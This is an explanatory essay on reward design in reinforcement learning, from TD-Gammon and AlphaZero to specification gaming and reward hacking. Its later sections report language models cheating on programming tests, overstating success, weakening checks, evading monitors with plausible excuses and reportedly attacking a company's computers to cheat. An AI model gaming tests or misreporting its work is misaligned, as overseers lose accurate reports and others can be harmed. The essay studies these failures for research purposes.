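Backgammon players race their checkers around a track in opposite directions, moving by the roll of two dice. A player can hit an opposing checker that stands alone and send it back, or form a blockade to hold up the opponent. Each turn has several hundred possible continuations when the dice rolls are included, so programs of the early 1990s couldn't search far ahead and had to evaluate positions well.

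*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, describes a program that learned this judgement, and his *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) gives a fuller account. A neural network takes in a position and estimates each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a "gammon", a win that counts double. The program scores the position that each legal move would lead to, then plays the move with the best expected outcome. It chooses moves for both sides this way, playing against itself.

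After each move, temporal-difference learning shifts the previous estimate towards the new one by changing the network's weights $w$:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at step $t$, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position $k$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly a correction affects earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result $z$ replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

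Suppose, as a simplification, that the program stored a separate estimate for each position. White's estimated chance of winning is 0.55, then Black rolls well and the estimate changes by −0.15, to 0.40. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.7$, the program lowers the estimate for the earlier position by 0.015, the one before that by 0.0105, and the one before that by about 0.007. If White later wins from a position with an estimate of 0.9, the last correction uses 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Only this last correction depends directly on who won, but over many games its effect spreads back to the opening.

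The network began with random weights and played so badly that games could last thousands of steps, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit the opponent's checkers and avoid leaving its own exposed. The best network of this kind, TD-Gammon 0.0, trained on 200,000 games and played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from expert games using hand-designed features, and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

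Tesauro then gave the network Neurogammon's features as extra inputs but did not change the reward. The features describe things that matter to experts, such as the strength of a blockade. Later versions also trained for longer and searched further ahead.

| Version | Expert features | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | No | Other programs | About level with the best |
| 1.0 | Yes | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | Lost by 13 points over 51 games |
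| 2.0 | Yes | Top players at the 1992 World Cup | Lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | Yes | Robertie | Lost by 1 point over 40 games |
| 3.0 | Yes | Kazaros | Won by 6 points over 20 games |

The matches were short for a game with dice, so the scores alone don't show whether the program played as well as the best humans. Expert analysis of its moves is better evidence. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best players. Kit Woolsey, another leading expert, studied dozens of its games and thought its judgement of positions was far better than his own, though its endgame technique was weaker.

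TD-Gammon also changed how people play backgammon. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls, such as a 2 and a 1, by "slotting", which means moving a checker to a useful point where the opponent may hit it. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers instead. Tesauro reports that Robertie published the analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the new move with success, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

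An expert who wrote hints for a backgammon program in 1990 would probably have included a bonus for slotting, which would have hurt the program's play. The expert features did not cause this problem because they only described positions, and the program learned how much weight to give each feature through training.

### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A designer would have struggled to write good hints for it. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist managed to find successful rules of thumb for Go.

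DeepMind's original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, avoided this problem by starting from human games. One network learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning, while another learned to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with random play and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, regardless of the margin.

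Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

$Q$ is the average estimate from earlier simulations that went through this move, $P$ is the probability the network gives the move, $N$ is the number of times simulations have tried it, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of these counts over all moves from the position. The constant $c$ sets how much the program explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

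For example, suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After 100 simulations, the search has visited A 90 times, with an average value of 0.10, and B 10 times, with an average of 0.25. With $c = 1$, A scores about 0.19 and B about 0.43, so the next simulation tries B. If B continues to do well, the search visits it more often, and training then raises the network's probability for B.

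The network trains on the game results and the search probabilities, as AlphaZero's does, so it learns from every move even though the reward is zero until the game ends.

In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while the older version used 48 TPUs across many machines. This result doesn't isolate the effect of removing human games from training, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that each of two changes to the network's design improved play by about 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

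They also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It started out stronger and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. This comparison is fairer, though it tests imitation without further practice.

AlphaGo Master is a closer test of starting from human games and then practising. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and had hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after 40 days and 29 million games of training. Human knowledge was evidently unnecessary for reaching this level. It may even have held Master back, but the two programs differed in too many ways to tell from this match.

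The match is limited evidence about the maxim because all these versions of AlphaGo learned from wins and losses. The human knowledge went into the starting policy, which is one of the places where the textbook's footnote recommends putting it. Starting from human knowledge doesn't rule out original play. Move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol, the most famous surprise in computer Go, came from the version of AlphaGo that had learned from people.

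### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to three games, with a separate network for each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), report these results:

| Game | Opponent | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | About 9 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
| Shogi | Elmo | About 12 hours | Won 91.2% of games |
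| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | About 13 days | Won 61% of games |

The training times were short because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 16 to train each network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years of work for one chip. For chess alone, the program played 44 million training games.

Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, judged positions with a formula people had built from features such as material (the value of the pieces on the board), king safety and pawn structure. It examined 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 60,000, but AlphaZero beat it even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. According to *Learning to Play*, AlphaZero was the first program to show that a general method can also be strong.

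Stockfish didn't learn from a reward. Its handwritten values for pieces were part of how it evaluated positions, so its loss to AlphaZero shows that a learned evaluation can beat a handwritten one. Silver and colleagues didn't test whether a hint in the reward does harm. That would require training two copies of AlphaZero, one with a bonus for captures and one without, and comparing their wins.

Earlier programs had also learned chess from results. Silver and colleagues' 2017 paper on AlphaZero describes NeuroChess, a 1995 program that learned to predict a game's result from 175 hand-designed features. It won only 13% of its games against an ordinary chess program. A later program, Meep, started from random weights, learned by self-play and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games, but it too relied on hand-designed features. Better networks, search during training and far more computing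 power probably account for most of the difference between these programs and AlphaZero.

### What the programs learned by themselves

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its play showed a grasp of territory and influence, and by 70 hours its games were balanced, with several battles going on at once. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to prefer some that were new to professionals. But it took until late in training to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

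McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for similar stages in chess. They recorded the activity inside AlphaZero's network for positions from human games. They then checked whether a simple linear formula could recover a human concept, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen, from that activity. They fitted each formula on up to 100,000 positions, tested it on others, and repeated this for different layers and stages of training. Many concepts were hard to recover at first and became much easier after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

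Formulas like these can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. So in a second analysis, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position from human concepts. Material began to matter after about 2,000 training steps, while king safety and mobility became important mainly after 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the piece values that best matched AlphaZero's evaluations were close to the usual ones.

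AlphaZero learned the value of pieces, and when to sacrifice them, without ever being rewarded for capturing one. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared versions from different stages of training. The version after 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost games because of it. The 32,000-step version evaluated material well but underestimated the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the 64,000-step version. A bonus for captures might have helped the earliest version, but if kept in the reward, it would also have penalised the later ones for sacrifices that win games.

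AlphaZero's choice of first move developed differently from that of human players. In the oldest recorded games, people nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the variety of openings grew over the centuries. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 legal first moves alike and then narrowed its choice. Some of what it learned also depended on chance. In one well-known position, two training runs gave about 90% probability to one defence, while two others gave more than 85% to another. Human experts consider the two defences about equally good.

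Because McGrath and colleagues mostly searched for concepts people already had, they could have missed knowledge that was new to humans. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find such knowledge and teach it. They compared the network's activity along the moves AlphaZero chose with its activity along worse moves, and treated each pattern that separated the two as a candidate concept.

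They kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts were no more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

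| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. No comparison group studied other material, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise may have just prompted the players to look for stranger moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. The experiment gives some evidence that AlphaZero learned ideas that the best human players had missed but could learn, but four players are too few to show how common such ideas are.

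In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points of material for six. If the reward had included 0.05 for every point of material gained and −0.05 for every point lost, the sacrifice would have reduced the reward by 0.15. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it would then have increased the expected total reward only if it raised the chance of winning by more than 7.5 percentage points.

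### Why wins were enough

The rules of these games define exactly who has won. Go's rule sets occasionally give different winners, so AlphaGo Zero's programmers trained it with a rule set that can also score unfinished games, and used Chinese rules for its matches. Outside games, designers seldom have such an exact definition of success.

Computers can also simulate games quickly. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games had taken an hour, playing them one after another would have taken about 5,000 years. By contrast, Tesauro pointed out that someone training a program to trade on financial markets might have only a fixed amount of past data. In board games, the program can also use the rules to look ahead and work out exactly where each move leads.

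Games also have to end for a player to receive a reward based on the result. In backgammon, the dice and the forward movement of the checkers ensure that even random play eventually produces a winner. Random chess players could shuffle their pieces for a very long time, so AlphaZero's training stopped overlong games and counted them as draws. AlphaGo Zero's training stopped games of Go after 722 moves and scored the board.

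Self-play matters just as much, because it provides an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who beats a grandmaster once in 10,000 games would need about that many games to see a win. Against a copy of itself, it would see both wins and losses from the start, and the copy would improve along with it. This works naturally in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but a robot fitting a key into a lock has no such opponent. *AlphaZe∗∗*, a paper on games with hidden information, places AlphaZero's success in such two-player games.

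Self-play can also go wrong if a program keeps playing the same few kinds of games, which never expose the weaknesses in its play. Tesauro thought the dice protected TD-Gammon by forcing it into varied positions, and he expected games without dice to need some other source of randomness. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero add random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so they sometimes try moves to which the network gives a low probability.

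### Knowledge outside the reward

The programs differed mainly in how much knowledge they received outside the reward.

| Program | Human games | Hand-designed features | Help from rules and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 0.0 | No | No | Compares the positions after each legal move |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | No | Yes | Same as version 0.0 |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Tree search, with quick simulated games to the end |
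| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Tree search and the symmetry of the board |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Tree search |

Even the programs without hand-designed features had some help from their designers. TD-Gammon 0.0 had separate inputs for a lone checker, which the opponent can hit, and for a pair, which the opponent can't land on. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it eight versions of every position to learn from. AlphaZero didn't use these extra versions, but its network still received the board as a grid, with separate layers for each type of piece.

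Search made the largest measurable difference. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played the move its network gave the highest probability. The lower rating was slightly below that of the first published version of AlphaGo.

None of this knowledge directly rewards a particular way of winning. The rules only determine which moves are possible and who has won, while search helps the program work out the consequences of its moves. The features in TD-Gammon 1.0 are closer to advice, since someone had to decide that blockades were worth measuring, and these features clearly improved its play. AlphaZero's designers also thought that some of Stockfish's specialised techniques, including a database of perfect endgame play, would probably have made their program stronger, but they left these out to see how far self-play could go without them.

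## Why do outcome-only rewards yield both new strategies and exploits?

Programs trained only on the results of board games found moves that experts admired. Agents trained on other tasks have also found ways to score well that defeat the designer's purpose, a problem researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. The same process produces both, because training keeps whatever scores well, and an outcome-only reward doesn't reflect whether the designer will approve of the agent's method.

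### How a rare strategy spreads

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give the rule that trained the original AlphaGo's move-choosing network during self-play. Once a game was over, training changed the network's weights $\rho$ for each move $a_t$ in position $s_t$ according to

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

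The derivative is the direction that makes the move more likely, and $z_t$ is +1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if that player lost. The rule does not depend on whether the move was conventional, brilliant or absurd.

Suppose an agent writes programs and gets a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests. Its usual approach passes 30% of the time. In 1% of attempts it tries a new approach, which always passes. As a simplification, suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each approach by its average reward, then rescales the two frequencies to add up to 100%. The new approach's share grows from 1% to 3%, 10%, 27% and then 55%, so after four rounds it is the agent's main approach.

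The rare approach could be a better algorithm, or it could be code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Either would spread at the same rate, which depends on how often the usual approach passes. If the usual approach passed 90% of the time, the rare one would need 44 rounds to reach half of all attempts. New strategies and exploits therefore both spread fastest where the usual approach mostly fails.

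### A move nobody objected to

In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, according to DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo*. That figure was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a player would choose the move, according to an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Lee said afterwards that it had convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

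The version of AlphaGo in the 2016 paper guided its search with a network trained on human games. But, as in AlphaGo Zero, the network's influence on a move shrank each time the search visited it, so the search could still choose a move people would almost never play if that move kept leading to good positions.

AlphaGo's surprising play was welcome because its reward covered everything the designers wanted. They wanted it to win under the rules of Go, and it did.

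### Forts, ramps and surfing

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a hide-and-seek experiment at OpenAI with a similarly simple reward but a less clear-cut result. Two teams of agents played in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and neither team received this reward. Agents were not rewarded for touching objects.

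At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. Ten million games later, the hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.

The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and "surf" it to the fort. This worked because the simulation let agents move even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

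Baker and colleagues count box surfing among the six stages of strategy that they present as the main result, but their closing discussion lists it with the "unwanted behaviors" that exploit inaccuracies in the simulation. Both descriptions are reasonable, because surfing is good evidence that competition produces new strategies but would be useless to a robot that has to move real boxes. The agents couldn't have learned this distinction from their reward, since seekers earned the same +1 for each step in which one of them saw a hider, however that seeker had got there.

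The reward also contained one rule about conduct, a penalty of 10 for straying too far from the play area. Packt Hub reports that without this penalty, hiders in rare cases learned to pick up a box and run away with it endlessly. This kept them hidden, but it wasn't the game the researchers wanted to study.

### Stories from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such surprises from more than 50 researchers. Most used evolutionary algorithms, which randomly change a population of designs and breed from those with the highest scores. The score serves the same purpose as a reward.

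| Task | What earned a high score | What evolved | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that move | Average speed over ten seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over | Let the bodies settle before measuring |
| Repairing a sorting program | Output with no numbers out of order | A program that returned an empty list | Changed the scoring or banned the behaviour |
| Finding new carbon structures | Low energy in a physics model | All the atoms at a single point | Patched the model, then gave up after another impossible result |
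| Walking on six legs | Speed while no foot touched the ground | A robot that walked on its elbows | Accepted it as a valid solution |
| Driving towards a light | Reaching the light | A robot that spun its way there | Accepted it as more robust than the standard design |

The last two look as odd as the first three, and they count as successes only because of what the researchers wanted. The elbow-walking robot came from a project on robots that keep moving after damage, where an unexpected gait is useful. The falling creatures did move quickly, but Karl Sims, who evolved them, had hoped to see walking or crawling.

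Lehman and colleagues also describe a robot arm with a disabled gripper. The researchers expected it to push a box around clumsily, but it learned to strike the box in a way that forced the gripper open and then closed it around the box. The paper classifies this as an exploited bug and the elbow walk as a valid solution, although each robot had found a way around a handicap. Someone who wanted an arm that still works when its gripper fails would probably swap the two labels or give both behaviors the same one.

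Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, put move 37 and undesirable solutions on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell them apart. This seems right if "objective" means without reference to what the designer wanted. But the distinction isn't arbitrary, because if falling over had occurred to Sims, he could have said in advance that he didn't want it.

### What the CoastRunners boat shows

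In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to earn these points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

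The boat's reward came from hitting targets and didn't depend on the result of the race, though writers often use the boat to show what goes wrong when an agent is rewarded only for results. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish quickly and had assumed that the score would reflect this. The targets were hints about how to win, since nobody would have minded if the boat had won without hitting any. Krakovna and colleagues likewise treat the boat as a case of badly designed shaping. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, it counts in favour of the maxim.

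However, the points came with the game, and OpenAI hadn't added them to help the agent learn. It assumed they measured success. Designers can break the maxim in this way while believing they are following it.

What counts as the outcome also depends on why someone is training the agent. Researchers often use old video games to compare learning algorithms, and Krakovna and colleagues note that for this purpose it doesn't matter whether an agent uses a loophole. Lehman and colleagues report that an agent playing Q\*bert found a bug that raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. That result was a success if the aim was to test how well an algorithm can raise a score.

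A reward for finishing the race would have removed the reason to circle in the lagoon, though the boat could still have rammed its rivals on the way to the line. A reward can also be exploited when it gives no hints about how to do the task. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot arm was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. The reward defined a stacked block so loosely that an overturned one also qualified.

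### Language models that pass the tests

Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass tests. The reward is outcome-only in form, but passing the tests is only a proxy for a working program.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's model o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of METR's test runs on HCAST, a large collection of mainly software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, though the tasks were also harder.

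Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had no concept of a race, o3 could often identify what people wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans to cheat matched the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time. But this ability doesn't change what training reinforces if a program that exploits the tests gets the same reward as one that works.

METR's evaluations gave the model no reward, so the cheating there is only indirect evidence of what o3 had learned in training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a more direct test by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers gave o3 beliefs about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward, then put the two in conflict. o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on.

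*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by altering the tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. Models were instructed to follow the description, so any model that passed the tests must have broken the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on tasks from large software projects with one altered test result, and 2.9% of the time on self-contained programming puzzles altered in the same way.

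They then tried several changes on tasks whose tests contradicted one another:

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | GPT-5, software projects | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | o3, software projects | 49% | 12% |

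Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made the models do worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read but not change the tests preserved their honest performance and prevented some cheating. The option to stop helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

METR had much less success with instructions. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs. The rate was 70% when METR added a request not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. With so few runs, these differences mean little. Zhong and colleagues' strictest instructions told the model to stop and point out a faulty test, so it had something else to do when it couldn't succeed honestly. METR's didn't, which may partly explain the different results.

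These rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary use, because honest work can't pass an impossible task. Rogero cites a 2026 analysis by Transluce, a research organisation, which searched real coding conversations for cases where models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the conversations contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Rates on harder tests were still high in 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of a test called MirrorCode.

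### Would a better measure be enough?

One response is that these exploits come from measuring the outcome badly, so the fix is a better measure. Krakovna and colleagues blame specification gaming on the description of the task, not on the learning algorithm. For the block-stacking arm, they would have the reward also require the red block to be the right way up and aligned with the blue one.

Repairs like this often work. After Sims fixed the errors in his simulations, his creatures moved in interesting and physically possible ways. METR also prefers repairing the scoring program to punishing a model caught cheating, because punishment can teach it to cheat in ways that are harder to see.

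On this view, greater capability is dangerous only while the measure is wrong. In Go, where the measure is exact, a more capable agent plays better. Where the measure is wrong, a better agent will find loopholes that a weaker one missed, as Krakovna and colleagues warn, but the designer also learns what to fix from each loophole that is discovered.

The opposing view is that no measure will ever be complete, so designers also need to say something about how to achieve the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) formalises this view by calling two rewards unhackable if the expected return on one can never rise while the other's falls. If an agent can choose at random between behaviours in any proportion, two rewards that rank its policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, giving every policy the same value.

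A small example shows why this condition is so demanding. Suppose that the stated reward puts three behaviours in the right order but overrates half-finished work:

| Behaviour | True value | Stated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Does half the job | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Does the whole job | 1 | 1 |

An agent that does the whole job 80% of the time and nothing otherwise averages 0.8 on both the stated reward and the true value. If it switches to always doing half the job, the stated reward rises to 0.9 while the true value falls to 0.5.

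The theorem proves only that training could make things worse along the way, and in this example the agent with the highest stated reward still does the whole job. The same paper shows that useful unhackable pairs always exist if the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from. The theorem also applies equally to outcome-only rewards and rewards that penalize bad conduct, so it gives a reason to distrust every measure but no particular reason to prefer measures of how the agent achieves the outcome.

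*Reward Function Design*, an online essay, goes further and argues that any reward based only on visible behaviour or the state of the world will eventually fail. The agent can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. The essay predicts that agents trained this way will behave well only when someone might notice, so a more capable agent would be more dangerous even if its record looked better.

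The evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor also found that stronger models cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models, while stronger models cheated less on a benchmark called SpecBench. Even a clear decline in detected cheating wouldn't settle the matter, because one side expects stronger models to cheat less and the other expects their cheating to be harder to detect.

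Detecting cheating is already difficult. Zhong and colleagues had language models read records of successful cheating, and these monitors caught 86–89% of cases on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the software projects. They missed some cases because the cheating model had offered a plausible excuse, such as compatibility with older software. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, compared ways to detect cheating. Checking the finished program with extra tests that the model never saw helped very little, while a language model acting as judge worked well in clear cases.

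In some recent cases, no check of the result could have helped, because even an exact check gives full marks to a correct answer that was copied or stolen. Rogero reports that Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of software problems. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

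Designers can fix exploits like the empty list or the overturned block by describing the result more carefully. To rule out theft, they have to address how the agent acts, through penalties, limits on what it can do, or rewards for approved methods. A solution hint can't replace these requirements on means. For example, a bonus for code that looks like an expert's would reward a model that had copied the expert's code.

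## Why do practitioners reward the method anyway?

Designers of robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs add solution hints to the reward mostly because an agent that never succeeds can't learn from a reward for success. They do this even though the hints can mislead the agent and don't prevent cheating.

### Twenty choices in a row

Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices, each between two options, and any mistake ruins the attempt. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) attempts. Until it succeeds, every attempt earns a reward of 0, whether the agent went wrong at the first choice or the last.

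If the designer adds a reward after the tenth choice, a random agent earns it about once in 1,024 attempts. Once the agent has learned the first ten choices, the other ten take about 1,024 more attempts. The table assumes that the agent learns from a single success and that a robot takes ten seconds per attempt.

| When the agent earns a reward | Attempts needed | Time for the robot |
|---|---|---|
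| After all 20 choices | 1,048,576 | 121 days |
| After the 10th and the 20th | 2,048 | Under 6 hours |
| After every correct choice | 40 | About 7 minutes |

A simulator that runs 1,000 attempts per second would finish the million attempts in about 17 minutes, so its designer wouldn't need hints. But with 40 choices, the same simulator would need about 35 years. Most real tasks are easier than this because several routes lead to the goal and the agent can recover from many mistakes.

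### A glider that couldn't learn from height

Section 16.8 of Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a case where the outcome-only reward failed and a different reward worked, but it doesn't discuss how this fits the maxim. Reddy and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated glider to gain height in thermals, which are rising columns of warm air. Every second, the program could increase, decrease or keep each of two angles, the angle at which the wing met the air and the bank angle, which turns the glider. Each episode lasted two and a half minutes, or 150 decisions.

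At first, the glider's reward was the height it had gained by the end of the episode, with a large penalty for touching the ground and no reward at other steps. The glider failed to learn in episodes of realistic length, even with a method that, like TD-Gammon's, passes credit back to earlier steps. Reddy and colleagues tried several rewards and got the best results from a weighted sum of the wind's vertical speed and vertical acceleration, given at every step. Learning then stabilized within a few hundred episodes, and the glider spiralled upwards.

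This difficulty differs from the one in the 20-choice task. The glider received a result after every flight, but that one number was the only feedback on 150 decisions made in turbulent air, where the glider could easily lose height even after a good turn.

The successful reward is also less of a hint than it looks. A glider climbs at the speed of the rising air minus the speed at which it sinks through that air, so rewarding rising air is close to rewarding height as the glider gains it. The reward for acceleration is more clearly a hint. But if we ignore discounting, the accelerations add up to the difference between the wind speed at the end of the flight and at the start, so the glider can't keep accumulating this reward by flying in circles.

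A later soaring study, *Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions* (2024), rewards the glider at every step with its climb rate minus a fiftieth of its distance in metres from the thermal's centre. The glider can't sense where the centre is, and a designer would rarely know outside a simulation. The penalty therefore lets the designer train the glider with information that would not be available to any real glider in flight.

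Games can have the same problem. Mathewson recounts that OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota, trained about ten times more slowly when its reward depended only on winning.

### What designers do in practice

Hints are common in published research on self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning and judged that 13 clearly included hints in the reward and another 2 arguably did. Designers rewarded cars for keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, staying in the same lane and steering straight at all times. But a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

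Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers closely, and eight of these had hints. None of the eight separated the hints from the goal, and only two acknowledged using hints. One of those two also reported that its cars, which raced in a video game, failed to find the best line around the track, partly because their reward encouraged them to stay in the middle.

Another check compared how each reward scores a car that stays parked and one that drives half the route and then crashes. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven scored the crash higher. By a rough estimate, even the most cautious reward would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers.

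These are mistakes about how much a crash matters, so they concern a requirement on means, not a hint. But designers may have a practical reason to set the crash penalty low. If it is high, a car that can't yet drive may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty as a temporary aid to learning, then raising it to its true value as the car improves.

Designers usually arrive at rewards like these by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and start again. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 experienced practitioners surveyed had too.

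### What handwritten hints cost

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward. Most were graduate students, and all had either worked with reinforcement learning or taken a course that covered it in depth. They designed the reward for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and scored a point for each one on which it wasn't hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty again at random.

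The outcome-only reward for this task is 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available learning algorithms could learn from it, but 29 of the 30 participants still added hints, such as a reward for not being thirsty. In 16 cases, the final reward failed to express the task for at least some positions of the food and water.

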